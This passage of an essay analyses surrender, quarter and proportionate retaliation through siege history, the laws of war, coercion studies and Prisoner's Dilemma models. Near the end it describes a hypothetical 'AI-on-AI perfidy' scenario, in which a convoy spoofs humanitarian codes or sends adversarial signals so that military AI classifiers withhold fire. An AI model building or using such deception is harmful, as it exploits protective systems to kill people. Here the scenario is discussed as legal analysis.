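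Spain provides a more direct test. In 1707, French and Spanish troops stormed the town of Xàtiva after its inhabitants and an English garrison had defended it stubbornly. The Duke of Berwick had the town razed, in his words "to prevent the like obstinacy" elsewhere. Seven years later he besieged Barcelona, where men, women and clergy joined in the defence. The defenders repeatedly refused to surrender and kept fighting after his troops got inside the walls. When the city's leaders asked for terms, Berwick told them he had the power to kill everyone, but he promised them their lives and forbade plunder. Razing Xàtiva had not stopped Barcelona from resisting.

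### Wellington's complaint

The best-known argument that mercy encourages resistance comes from the Duke of Wellington, who commanded the British army in Spain during the Peninsular War against Napoleon. In early 1812 he besieged two Spanish fortresses that the French held near the Portuguese border. According to Goodlad's *Ciudad Rodrigo and Badajoz*, the British lost about 1,100 men in taking Ciudad Rodrigo and suffered almost 5,000 casualties in the siege of Badajoz. They stormed Ciudad Rodrigo on 19 January and captured most of its garrison of 1,800. Badajoz, with a garrison of about 4,000, fell on the night of 6 April.

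Both garrisons had refused to surrender at the breach, and the British spared most survivors in both places. Daly's *Storm and Sack* quotes an officer at Badajoz who didn't believe anyone had killed "a single Frenchman" in cold blood.

Eight years later, Wellington wrote to the politician George Canning that he would have been justified in killing both garrisons. If he had killed the first, at Ciudad Rodrigo, he said, "it is probable that I should have saved 5,000 men at the second". He therefore thought that refusing quarter to a garrison that resisted an assault was "not a *useless* effusion of blood".

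His figure is too high, even if he was right about the effect. By custom, a garrison was expected to surrender once there was a breach, and by then many of his men had already fallen in the trenches and in attacks on the outer forts. Daly puts the losses in the final assault at 3,713, so a surrender at the breach would have saved at most that many.

The French had another reason to fight on. In the Lieber Institute's *The Sack of Cities* (2026), Daly explains that the garrisons were following a general order Napoleon had issued in 1810. According to Goodlad, governors had to endure at least one assault before surrendering. Like the British statute against yielding to pirates, the order was meant to deter surrender by changing what people could expect from their own side, and the French governors, unlike the sailors, obeyed it.

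The timing also counts against Wellington's argument. Napoleon issued the order more than a year before Ciudad Rodrigo fell, and the French in Badajoz had already held out through two British sieges in May and June 1811, so the mercy Wellington regretted can't have caused either.

Wellington knew about the order, however, and thought that mercy explained it. In his letter he accused the French of taking advantage of "the humanity of modern warfare". Napoleon could more easily tell his governors to fight on if he expected the enemy to spare them afterwards, and the soldiers might have been less willing to obey if they had expected to die. This explanation is hard to rule out, though Daly (2022), in *Surrender*, also traces the resistance to a gradual shift in ideas of military honour towards admiring stubbornness.

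The defenders of Badajoz also had some reason to think they would win. The French commander in southern Spain reported that the garrison was sure no force, however large, could get through the breaches. Wellington's men attacked the breaches more than 40 times in two hours, and every attack failed. The town fell because other troops used ladders to climb the castle wall and a distant bastion. A garrison that confident may keep fighting no matter what the attacker threatens.

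Wellington would also have had to change what French soldiers expected of the British in general. Daly's *Garrisons* (2022) contrasts the mercy the British showed the French in Spain with three earlier assaults, at Montevideo in South America and at Seringapatam and Gawilghur in India, where British troops killed Spanish and Indian defenders. Wellington had commanded at Gawilghur. Daly attributes the difference largely to a code of honour that British and French soldiers shared. A French governor could therefore expect mercy because he was French, whatever the custom about breaches.

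The British punished the wrong people at Badajoz. For about three days, soldiers plundered the town and raped and murdered the Spanish inhabitants they had supposedly come to liberate. Daly estimates that about 125 civilians died. This may have rewarded the troops or satisfied their wish for revenge, but it gave the next French governor little reason to surrender. The following year, the garrison of San Sebastián also refused to surrender after its walls were breached, and the British stormed and sacked that town too.

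The French general Louis-Gabriel Suchet came closer to the result Wellington had in mind. In 1811 his troops stormed Tarragona and hunted down much of its Spanish garrison. Suchet blamed the captured governor, who hadn't surrendered when the wall was breached. The governor replied that no law forbade him to resist an assault he thought he could beat. About six months later, Suchet warned the Spanish commander at Valencia that he wouldn't be able to restrain his soldiers if they had to storm the city, and offered honourable terms. Valencia surrendered within days. Tarragona may have made the warning more frightening, but the commander may simply have expected to lose.

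### After the deadline

Once an assault has begun, the threat makes the defenders harder to defeat. A soldier who expects to die if he surrenders has nothing to lose by fighting on, even if he has only a 1% chance of surviving. Leeson's pirates had the same problem on a smaller scale, since a merchant crew that had resisted and lost might make one last attack on the pirates who came to kill them.

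An attacker who refuses quarter therefore needs his threat to work fairly often. Suppose an attacker loses 3,700 men in an assault if the defenders know they can give up, and 5,000 (an invented figure) if they fight to the death. Even if every garrison would resist a merciful attacker, the harsh policy only reduces his losses if it persuades more than 26% of garrisons to surrender at the breach. This calculation leaves out the prisoners he kills.

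In the castle at Badajoz, where the attackers gave little quarter, many of the defenders retreated into the keep and fought from stair to stair until the British killed them. That same night, about 2,000 French soldiers behind the breaches surrendered when British troops came at them from inside the town, and most of the prisoners lived. If Wellington had killed the garrison of Ciudad Rodrigo in January, those 2,000 men would have had good reason to keep fighting.

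## The case for honouring every surrender

Under the customs of siege warfare, the French soldiers who surrendered behind the breaches at Badajoz had done so too late to have any right to be spared. The alternative is to spare everyone who surrenders, however late, as international law now requires of every army.

### The rule in law

In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union army adopted a code of conduct drafted by the jurist Francis Lieber. The Lieber Code denied troops the right to declare that they would give no quarter, but it left two exceptions. A commander could refuse quarter if his own force couldn't survive with prisoners to look after, and troops could refuse it to enemies known to give none. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 contain neither exception. They forbid soldiers to kill an enemy who has surrendered, and separately forbid anyone to declare that no quarter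 will be given. The Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court, makes such a declaration a war crime.

The law therefore covers the announced policy as well as the killing. A commander who followed the old siege custom today would commit a crime by making the threat, even if the town surrendered and nobody died.

The protection is narrower than a pardon. A prisoner keeps his life and has a right to decent treatment, but his captors may hold him until the war ends and try him for war crimes. A man who raises his hands and then starts shooting again loses that protection.

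### Why a threat needs a safe way out

The main strategic argument for the rule comes from the study of coercion. As Schelling observed, a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if compliance is safe. Governments often neglect to give that assurance. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) found that American National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 contain, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances. Pauly also cites estimates that American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count them.

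Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that great power can make a challenger's threats more believable but its promises not to demand more less believable. A strong challenger can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily make another demand after the target complies. They argue that it can make up for this with a record of restraint towards those who complied in the past.

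They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded recognition of its claim to some islands that Japan administers, and threatened to harass American forces in the area if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces there and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over other islands or had later pressed for more.

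Respondents who read that China had kept its bargain were about 13% less willing to resist, though they took the threat just as seriously as the others did. When China had the stronger forces, respondents believed its threat more and its promise less. Their belief in the promise fell by about half as much as their belief in the threat rose, so on balance China's strength made them more willing to give in.

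The experiment suggests that an agent can be known for restraint without weakening its threats. But China had shown restraint towards a country that had made a deal with it. Under universal quarter, an army also spares people who refused every offer and fought. Cebul and colleagues didn't test whether sparing such people makes a threat less frightening. Their respondents also had nothing at stake.

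Pauly describes how a promise not to punish can fail even when it is sincere. The target may face several demands, so giving way on one doesn't end the punishment. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about their nuclear weapons. Or one adversary may promise not to punish the target while others still can. Saddam Hussein came to believe that complying would not end the sanctions on Iraq. He told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and defied the inspectors.

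A surrendering soldier also has to rely on more than one person. A general may have promised to spare him, but a frightened private will be the first to point a rifle at him, and guards he has never seen will run the camp. At Drogheda, a colonel's promise didn't protect the men who trusted it. A rule of sparing everyone is at least easy for the private to apply, because he doesn't have to work out whether the man in front of him surrendered before the deadline.

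The model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* implies that threats are widely useful because they help a state get a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. A garrison that expects to die whether or not it surrenders needs an assurance, because it will fight unless someone convinces it that surrendering will save its life.

### What mercy to latecomers costs

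As the surrender inequality showed, sparing resisters can persuade a garrison to fight. The size of this cost depends partly on how many defenders survive the fighting itself. Suppose the attacker makes the same promise to all defenders, and they believe with probability q that he will keep it. A defender who fights and loses has a probability s of living through the fighting. If he does, he can still surrender and rely on the same promise. Fighting is then worth

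p + (1 − p) × s × q × c,

while surrendering at once is worth q × c. He surrenders early only when

q > p ÷ (c × (1 − (1 − p) × s)).

With his chance of winning (p) at 0.2 and the value of captivity (c) at 0.6, as before, the trust he needs depends on how dangerous the fighting is:

| Chance of living through a lost fight (s) | Trust needed for early surrender (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 |
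| 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 1 | impossible |

If everyone who fights and loses dies in the fighting, mercy to those who surrender late makes no difference, and the threshold is still one third, as in the original inequality. But if more than about 83% of the losers survive the fighting, even a defender who is certain of the attacker's word does better to fight first and surrender only if he loses. Wellington's complaint is therefore correct in principle for battles that most losers survive.

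The attacker can reduce this disadvantage without killing prisoners, for example by using heavier guns. If those guns cut the defenders' chance of surviving a lost fight from 0.6 to 0.3, the trust they need to surrender falls from 0.64 to 0.44.

The attacker can also offer better terms to those who surrender early, as besiegers did when they let a garrison march out with its weapons. Suppose early surrender on such terms is worth 0.8 to a defender and late captivity is still worth 0.6. The defender surrenders early when q × 0.8 is greater than 0.2 + 0.8 × s × q × 0.6. At s = 0.6, his trust q only has to exceed about 0.39. Even if everybody lives through the fighting (s = 1), it has to exceed about 0.63, whereas no amount of trust was enough under the earlier terms. The attacker can therefore keep a deadline without killing the people who miss it.

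Sparing latecomers also gives later defenders evidence that the attacker is merciful. An attacker who spares the men he captures in an assault provides this evidence every time he wins, even if none of those men trusted him beforehand.

This could more than make up for the higher threshold. Suppose one attacker kills all resisters, and defenders believe his promises with probability 0.3. They need a probability of at least 0.33 to surrender, so they fight. Another attacker spares everyone, and defenders believe him with probability 0.9. With s at 0.6, they need 0.64, so they surrender. These levels of trust are invented, and the argument over which policy is better depends largely on whether sparing resisters raises trust that far. The pirates Leeson describes killed crews that resisted, yet merchant sailors still believed their promise to spare those who surrendered.

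The universal rule has a much clearer advantage once the defenders are losing, when a threat to kill latecomers only prolongs the fight. If a defender's chance of winning has fallen to 1%, he needs a trust of only about 0.04 to surrender, even if s is still 0.6.

### Surrender across battles

Lehmann and Zhukov studied surrender in 597 battles from 82 wars between 1939 and 2011. For each of the 1,720 pairs of opponents in these battles, they compared the number of soldiers who surrendered with recent surrenders elsewhere in the same war. More soldiers surrendered when others had recently done so. In a simulated summer battle of the Second World War, adding 300,000 recent Soviet surrenders raised the expected number of Soviet soldiers who surrendered from about 69,000 to about 297,000. Heavy casualties in earlier battles had no clear effect, which suggests that soldiers were reacting more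 to news of surrenders than to news of losses.

Lehmann and Zhukov tested whether surrender is contagious. They had no measure of how captors treated their prisoners, and the closest substitute was whether the opponent had ratified the Geneva Conventions. Ratification by itself made no detectable difference to how many soldiers surrendered. But surrender spread from battle to battle when the opponent had ratified, while past surrenders had no discernible effect in the roughly 30% of cases where it hadn't. Their explanation is that soldiers are more willing to follow their comrades' example when they expect to be safe in captivity.

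Ratification is a poor guide to treatment, however. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, so some of the largest surrenders in the data, those of Soviet soldiers in 1941, count as surrenders to a government that had promised to treat prisoners well. Yet Germany was one of the worst captors. Two of every three Soviet prisoners in German hands died, the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace told Rutgers Today.

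Wallace also found that democracies are half as likely as autocracies to commit the worst abuses. If soldiers knew this and acted on it, they should surrender more readily to democracies, but Lehmann and Zhukov found no such pattern. Their method sets aside lasting differences between armies and between wars, though, so it might miss much of the effect of a stable policy towards prisoners. Their results fit the view that good treatment encourages surrender, but give it little direct support.

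### The Eastern Front

In the war between Germany and the Soviet Union, both sides killed prisoners and both issued orders to stop. On 6 June 1941, about two weeks before the invasion, the German high command ordered its troops to shoot captured political commissars, the Communist Party officials attached to Soviet units. Keitel (1941), in *Directives for the Treatment of Political Commissars*, instructed senior commanders to pass the order on by word of mouth.

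Germany's order to shoot captured Soviet commissars didn't stay secret. *Take (No) Prisoners! The Red Army and German POWs, 1941–1943* (Edele, 2016) describes how Soviet newspapers and political officers told the troops it was an order to shoot either all officers or all prisoners. As a result, a policy aimed at one small group gave every Soviet soldier a reason to fear capture.

According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Commissar Order*, German field commanders met much stronger resistance once Soviet soldiers knew about the shootings. The leadership withdrew the order in May 1942 at the commanders' urging. The editors of Keitel's directive date Hitler's formal repeal to 6 March 1942 and describe it as partly a concession to commanders who opposed the order.

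The commanders' complaint is useful evidence because they were close to the fighting and were criticising their own side's policy. It isn't conclusive, since Soviet resistance could have stiffened for other reasons, and officers who disliked the order had a motive to stress the military harm it did. The repeal was also unlikely to restore trust, because Germany kept treating other prisoners badly.

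The Soviet leadership learned a similar lesson. From the start of the war its formal policy was to take prisoners, but some units shot them anyway. In July 1941, a political officer warned that these killings embittered German soldiers and strengthened their resistance. On 6 November, Stalin said in a speech that the Soviet people's task was to exterminate every German who had entered the country as an occupier. He didn't say whether this included prisoners, and he kept ordering his generals to capture Germans. Many soldiers still took the speech as an order to kill every German, and some officers read it out to their men as one.

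On 23 February 1942 Stalin reversed the message of his earlier speech. He called the idea that the Red Army aimed to exterminate the German people "stupid nonsense", and said that it spared soldiers who surrendered. Edele attributes the change to the results of the earlier speech, because Germans who expected the Red Army to shoot them fought harder to avoid capture. The army also began to enforce the policy, and a month later it tried a lieutenant for shooting a German he was supposed to take to headquarters for questioning.

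Edele's figures for the average number of German prisoners that Soviet reception points registered each day seem to show the effect of the November speech:

| Period | Prisoners per day |
|---|---|
| 22 June to 22 July 1941 | 48 |
| 21 to 31 August 1941 | 108 |
| 1 September to 1 October 1941 | 51 |
| 2 October 1941 to 1 January 1942 | 27 |

The last figure is surprisingly low, given that the Red Army was advancing outside Moscow in December and advancing armies usually take more prisoners. But the period it covers also includes the five weeks before Stalin spoke. A low count could mean that fewer Germans surrendered or that Soviet soldiers shot more of those who did. Only fewer surrenders would show that Germans were responding to a known policy.

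Survival after capture improved. About 30% of the soldiers whom the German army listed as missing on this front reached Soviet reception points in 1941, 40% in 1942, 63% in 1943 and 83% in 1944. Many of the others had died in battle or from the cold. We can't attribute all of the improvement to the new policy, since the Red Army was also winning and becoming more disciplined.

An order from the top changed soldiers' conduct only slowly. At Stalingrad, some Soviet soldiers shot captives even though their commanders had offered rewards for bringing them in alive. Some officers decided that the promise of safety applied only to Germans who had deserted. One political officer asked why his men should share their bread with prisoners when the Germans were killing Soviet prisoners. Wallace thinks democracies treat prisoners better mainly because they fear this kind of retaliation. An army that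 honours surrenders may therefore protect its own captured soldiers, even if it doesn't persuade the enemy to give up.

Leaders still make declarations that soldiers could read in more than one way. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the American defence secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". An Iranian soldier who took him literally would have had less reason to surrender, regardless of how American troops treated their prisoners. It is unclear whether the statement changed anyone's conduct.

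### Leaders with nowhere to go

Civil wars provide a test of what happens when surrender becomes less attractive to one group. A losing ruler could once retire abroad, as Uganda's Idi Amin did in Saudi Arabia. That became riskier in 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet.

In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), Krcmaric compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with those who hadn't. Before 1998 the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, the leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go. His dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), also found that civil wars after 1998 lasted significantly longer when such leaders were in power. It found no sign of a difference before 1998.

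This is better evidence than the prisoner counts, because leaders with clean records faced the same changes in world politics but had much less to fear from a court. It fits the surrender inequality, because a leader who expects prison instead of comfortable exile values giving up less, so he fights on with worse odds. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, one of Krcmaric's examples, held on until rebels killed him in 2011. He also had reason to distrust promises. In 2003 he had given up his nuclear programme after the United States and Britain worked to convince him that he would be safe, and eight years later their aircraft helped to overthrow him.

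The threat of prosecution may also deter atrocities. Krcmaric found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before, as one would expect if they wanted to keep exile open. This is the weaker of the two findings, since it only compares two periods and much else changed after the Cold War. If both are right, threatening prosecution works like threatening to kill a garrison that misses its deadline. It discourages people from doing what it punishes, but gives those who have already done it a reason to keep fighting.

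A government that honours every surrender still has to decide whether to prosecute. It can promise to spare a defeated ruler's life and then put him on trial. If it wants him to leave sooner, it may have to offer him more than the law of quarter requires and give up some deterrence.

### Pretending to surrender

A defender who fights first and surrenders later takes advantage of universal quarter, but the rule allows this. Someone who fakes a surrender to attack does much more damage, because he makes it dangerous to accept anyone's surrender.

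Suppose a captor gains g from accepting a real surrender and loses L from accepting a false one. If a fraction f of surrenders are false, accepting them is worthwhile only when

(1 − f) × g > f × L.

If accepting a false surrender does ten times as much harm as accepting a real one does good, soldiers who care only about their own losses will stop accepting surrenders once more than one in 11 is false. A man who fakes a surrender gains from it once, but his comrades may then be refused when they try to surrender honestly.

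Article 37 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. Standard examples are pretending to surrender and misusing the red cross.

Captors can also make surrender safer to accept by ordering men to drop their weapons, come out one at a time and keep their hands in view. This reduces L, the harm from accepting a false surrender, so soldiers can go on accepting surrenders even when some are false. But these steps take time and cover, which soldiers in the middle of an assault may not have.

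### Surrendering to machines

A machine that follows the rule must recognise when someone is surrendering. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2015 that difficulty in doing so isn't always a moral obstacle to using autonomous weapons. If a weapon strikes soon after launch, its targets have little chance to surrender anyway, as with an artillery shell. He was more worried about weapons that operate for long periods, because people may try to surrender while the weapon is still searching for targets.

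Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to machines controlled by people. In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone and followed it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. The Russians had held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. A human operator can understand an improvised sign at once, but an autonomous weapon might not recognise it unless its designers had prepared it for unusual signals. A drone also can't take anyone into custody, so the soldier has to cross open ground, perhaps under fire from his own side.

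An army could use robots to accept surrenders that would be too risky for its soldiers, because an attack by a man who is only pretending to surrender may destroy nothing but the robot. If that loss is no greater than the gain from a real surrender, accepting surrenders remains worthwhile until half of them are false, compared with one in 11 in the earlier example.

The danger is greater when a machine's decision to hold fire exposes people behind it. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine an AI surveillance system watching a convoy at dusk. The vehicles send out humanitarian identification codes and move like ambulances, so the system classifies them as medical and a second system withholds fire. Minutes later, the unmanned convoy releases armed drones that kill the defenders.

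White and his co-authors call the result a compliance paradox. The more reliably a system respects protected status, the more an enemy gains by faking that status. An enemy may not need a recognisable sign. It could send a signal that looks like random noise to a person but is designed so that the other side's software classifies it as a medical convoy.

False surrenders are a bigger problem when a whole fleet runs the same software. A false white flag might fool one human patrol and make the next more careful, but a trick that works on one machine may work on all of them until someone corrects the fault. The same uniformity would help an honest enemy, who could learn from one encounter how every machine in the fleet will respond to a surrender.

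The existing ban may not cover such tricks, because Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence and belief, and software arguably has neither. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that the ban should apply whenever someone deliberately causes a system to grant protection and then exploits this to harm people. Otherwise, they warn, states would have a strong incentive to build systems that ignore protective signals. Proving intent would still be difficult, since a state could say that its own system had learned the trick without anyone designing it to deceive.

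## The case for retaliation that is known to be limited

Advocates of proportionate retaliation want an adversary to know that an agent will respond to any attack or broken agreement, and that its response will stop at a certain point. This limit applies while the two sides are still in dispute, whereas an army's policy of honouring every surrender limits what it does to enemies after they stop fighting. Much of the advocates' case comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma played repeatedly by the same two players.

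### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. The first tournament, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), had 14 entries and games of 200 moves, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each and two that always defected would score 200 each. The simplest entry, the copying strategy tit for tat, won with an average score of 504.

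The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first, except perhaps in the last couple of moves. One of them punished a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, and it finished seventh. Tit for tat punished each defection once, then went back to cooperating if the other player did.

Axelrod thought that tit for tat did well partly because other players could easily recognise it. An entry called Downing illustrates this. It estimated whether its own moves affected the other player's, and defected if they seemed not to. It initially assumed that they had no effect, so it opened every game with two defections. Tit for tat and the runner-up responded in a way that led Downing to calculate that it would earn more by cooperating, but its games against the other nice programs deteriorated.

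In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player needs the other player's cooperation, so it helps if she can see how he will respond to her moves. In chess, he would gain by hiding his plans, since any mistake his opponent makes helps him. Axelrod concluded that someone playing tit for tat should be glad for others to know it, provided the game is likely to last. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating is the best response to tit for tat only if the next round matters at least two-thirds as much as the current one. He added that it would be worth even more to be known as a bully, who defects as often as the other player will put up with and never tolerates a defection in return. But a player would have to get through many low-scoring rounds before anyone believed he was one.

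All 62 entrants to the second tournament could read about the first, and tit for tat won again. Tit for two tats, a more lenient program that punishes only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second. One of its opponents, Tester, defected at the start to see whether the other player would retaliate. If not, Tester soon began defecting every other move. Against tit for two tats, this earns 5 and 3 points in turn, an average of 4, and leaves tit for two tats with an average of 1.5. Tester itself came only 46th, because many other programs did retaliate.

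Tit for tat's success is less general than its fame suggests. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, revived the surviving code and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. The runner-up, which played much like tit for tat but could also break out of a cycle of retaliation, won 31%. However, they found that the original set of opponents had been especially favourable to tit for tat. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, likewise found that its success depends on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how the winner is chosen.

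### How one mistake spreads

Tit for tat has no such escape. Suppose two players who both use it have been cooperating, and the first defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **Second player** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

When two players each copy the other's previous move, one mistaken defection makes them take turns retaliating, and they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake can end this alternation or make things worse. If the player who is due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who is due to cooperate defects by accident, both then defect and earn 1 point each in every round until somebody makes another mistake.

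Making fewer mistakes doesn't solve the problem. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula by which two such players average 2.25 in the long run if accidental defections and accidental cooperation are equally likely, however rare both are. When mistakes are rarer, feuds start less often but last longer, because it takes another mistake to end them.

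Axelrod's first tournament included a similar feud. A program called Joss played tit for tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other player had cooperated. Against tit for tat, Joss first defected without provocation on move 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting. Another unprovoked defection on move 25 led both to defect for the rest of the game. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, when each could have had 600.

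Axelrod compared this with blood feuds, and suggested returning only "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". If each reply does 90% as much harm as the one before, an injury of 100 leads to replies of 90, 81, 73 and so on, and the harm adds up to 1,000 before the feud dies out. If each reply does a third as much harm as the one before, the total is only 150. The smaller ratio also keeps replies shrinking when resentment makes people feel each injury as 20% worse than it was, whereas a nine-tenths rule would then make replies grow by 8% each time.

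### How much to forgive

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't partly defect, so one who wants to punish less has to punish less often. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After a defection, it still cooperates with probability q and otherwise defects. If q is too high, other players will take advantage.

Call the four payoffs T (5, the temptation), R (3, the reward), P (1, the punishment) and S (0, the sucker's payoff), and suppose the players are patient enough to value the next round as much as this one. A player who knows q considers defecting once and then cooperating again. He gains T − R, or 2, straight away. In the next round he meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, and then gets S instead of R, a loss of 3. He has nothing to gain by defecting if (1 − q) × (R − S) is at least T − R, which means

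q ≤ 1 − (T − R) ÷ (R − S) = 1/3.

He could also defect in every round. He would then get T each time the generous player forgave him and P each time she didn't, an average of qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than the R he gets from cooperating if

q ≤ (R − P) ÷ (T − P) = 1/2.

The policy has to deter both kinds of defection, so the best rate of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits, here one third. The table shows what happens above and below that rate. Its last column gives the average number of retaliations that follow one accidental defection between two generous players, which is (1 − q) ÷ q. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves trace the rule of using the smaller limit to earlier work by Molander.

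| Forgiveness rate (q) | Net gain from defecting once | Average from always defecting | Retaliations after one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | endless |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.67 |

If a player forgives less than one third of defections, an opponent gains nothing by defecting, but feuds last longer than they need to. Between one third and one half, the opponent gains from an occasional defection but not from constant defection. Above one half, the opponent does better by always defecting than by cooperating. Knowing the rate doesn't tell the opponent which defections the player will forgive, so the opponent can't time them as Tester did against tit for two tats.

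Simulations have produced results close to this figure. In an experiment that Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe, 100 strategies competed and the more successful ones spread. Strategies that nearly always defected did best at first, by exploiting the cooperative ones. When few cooperators were left to exploit, a strategy close to tit for tat overtook them, and was then replaced by a more generous one that forgave about a third of defections. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth (2007) ran a similar contest with 225 strategies. Increasingly forgiving strategies took the lead, and the last of them forgave 36% of defections.

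The one-third figure applies only to these payoffs. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 5.5, the best rate of forgiveness falls to about one sixth. An agent therefore can't tell how often it can safely forgive unless it knows how much its counterpart would gain by defecting.

### When violations go unseen

These calculations assume that each player sees every defection. Suppose instead that a violation gains someone g and that the victim detects it with probability d. If the penalty is F, the violator can expect g − d × F, so the penalty deters him only if

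F ≥ g ÷ d.

If the victim detects one violation in four, the penalty must be at least four times the gain to deter violations. If the penalty only equals the gain, the violator still keeps three-quarters of the gain on average.

By this calculation, penalties that only match the gain don't deter, but penalties limited to the size of the harm sometimes can. If a factory saves $1 million by dumping waste that does $5 million of damage, a penalty equal to the damage deters it even when inspectors catch only one case in four. A penalty equal to the harm is too small when the harm is about the same size as the gain, as with a simple theft.

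A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, but it is risky because the victim may be wrong about who committed the violation or whether one happened. An innocent party that suffers four times the supposed gain has good reason to hit back, and the resulting feud starts with a large retaliation. Better detection avoids this problem by allowing a smaller penalty. If the victim detects 80% of violations, the penalty needs to be only 1.25 times the gain. Axelrod argued that an arms control agreement can last only if each side detects violations before they add up to a decisive advantage. He also recommended splitting agreements into many small steps, so that nobody can gain much by cheating on any one.

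The victim can also stop cooperating for a while. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma a player gains 2 by defecting once and loses 2 in every later round of mutual defection, and that each round matters 90% as much as the one before. If the victim notices only a quarter of defections, the defector must lose at least 8 each time he is caught, four times what he gained. He loses about 8.4 if she suspends cooperation for six rounds, but only about 7.4 if she suspends it for five. If she never cooperated again, he would lose 18, far more than deterrence requires, and a single misunderstanding would end cooperation for good. If each round matters only 30% as much as the one before, he loses less than 1 even if she never cooperates again, so he defects anyway.

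### Massive retaliation and flexible response

In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would deter aggression mainly through its power to retaliate massively, in places and by means of its own choosing. The policy implied that the United States might answer even a local Communist attack with nuclear weapons. It appealed to President Eisenhower partly because bombs cost less than an army large enough to match the Soviet and Chinese ones.

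Critics doubted that any president would start a nuclear war over a small provocation, especially once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. An adversary who shared that doubt could take a little at a time without ever triggering the threatened response. The detection formula applies here too, with d as the chance that the United States carries out its threat. Suppose a provocation is worth 3 to the adversary. A punishment of 1,000 that he thinks is 0.1% likely gives him an expected loss of only 1, so it deters him less than a punishment of 5 that he thinks is 90% likely, which gives him an expected loss of 4.5 and is enough to stop him. Four months after Dulles's speech, Communist forces in Vietnam captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu, and the United States did not intervene.

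President Kennedy's administration turned to flexible response in 1961, and NATO adopted a version of it in 1967. NATO planned to meet an attack with conventional forces if it could, escalate deliberately if that failed, and keep all-out nuclear war as the last resort. This plan made a modest first reply easier to believe, but it set no firm ceiling on retaliation, because NATO purposely left unclear when it would use nuclear weapons.

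Many Europeans disliked the change because they feared that Soviet leaders who expected a limited reply might decide they could bear the losses of a war in Europe. The Soviet Union attacked no NATO member under either policy, so we can't tell from its behaviour in Europe which policy deterred it better. From 1965, the United States gradually increased its bombing of North Vietnam, and the North kept fighting. Some American officers blamed the gradual approach for giving it time to adapt. But North Vietnam's leaders cared so much about winning that heavier bombing might not have stopped them either.

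Axelrod discusses a proposal by Betts that comes closer to setting a known limit on retaliation. If the Soviet Union mobilised troops in Eastern Europe, the United States would automatically send one division for every three Soviet ones. Because the response would be automatic, Soviet leaders could recognise it as standard procedure and not as preparation for an attack. If they responded in the same proportion, nine Soviet divisions would lead the United States to send three, the Soviet Union would then add one, and the build-up would end.

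### Osgood's announced concessions

A limit on retaliation can stop a quarrel from growing, but it may not end one in which both sides already defect every time. Two tit-for-tat players in that position keep defecting until one of them cooperates unprompted. If she cooperates once and then goes back to copying, they take turns defecting. If she cooperates twice in a row, the other player copies her first move in the second round, and both cooperate from then on. She gives up one point in the first round and gains two in each later round.

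The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a plan of this kind for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He wanted the United States to announce a series of small concessions in advance, invite the Soviet Union to make its own, and carry out the series on schedule whether or not it did. Each concession was to be easy to verify and too small to endanger the country's ability to retaliate. If the Soviet Union took advantage, the United States would resist just enough to reverse the Soviet gain, then continue with the plan. Osgood expected suspicious leaders to dismiss a single concession as a trick, but thought a series would be harder to dismiss.

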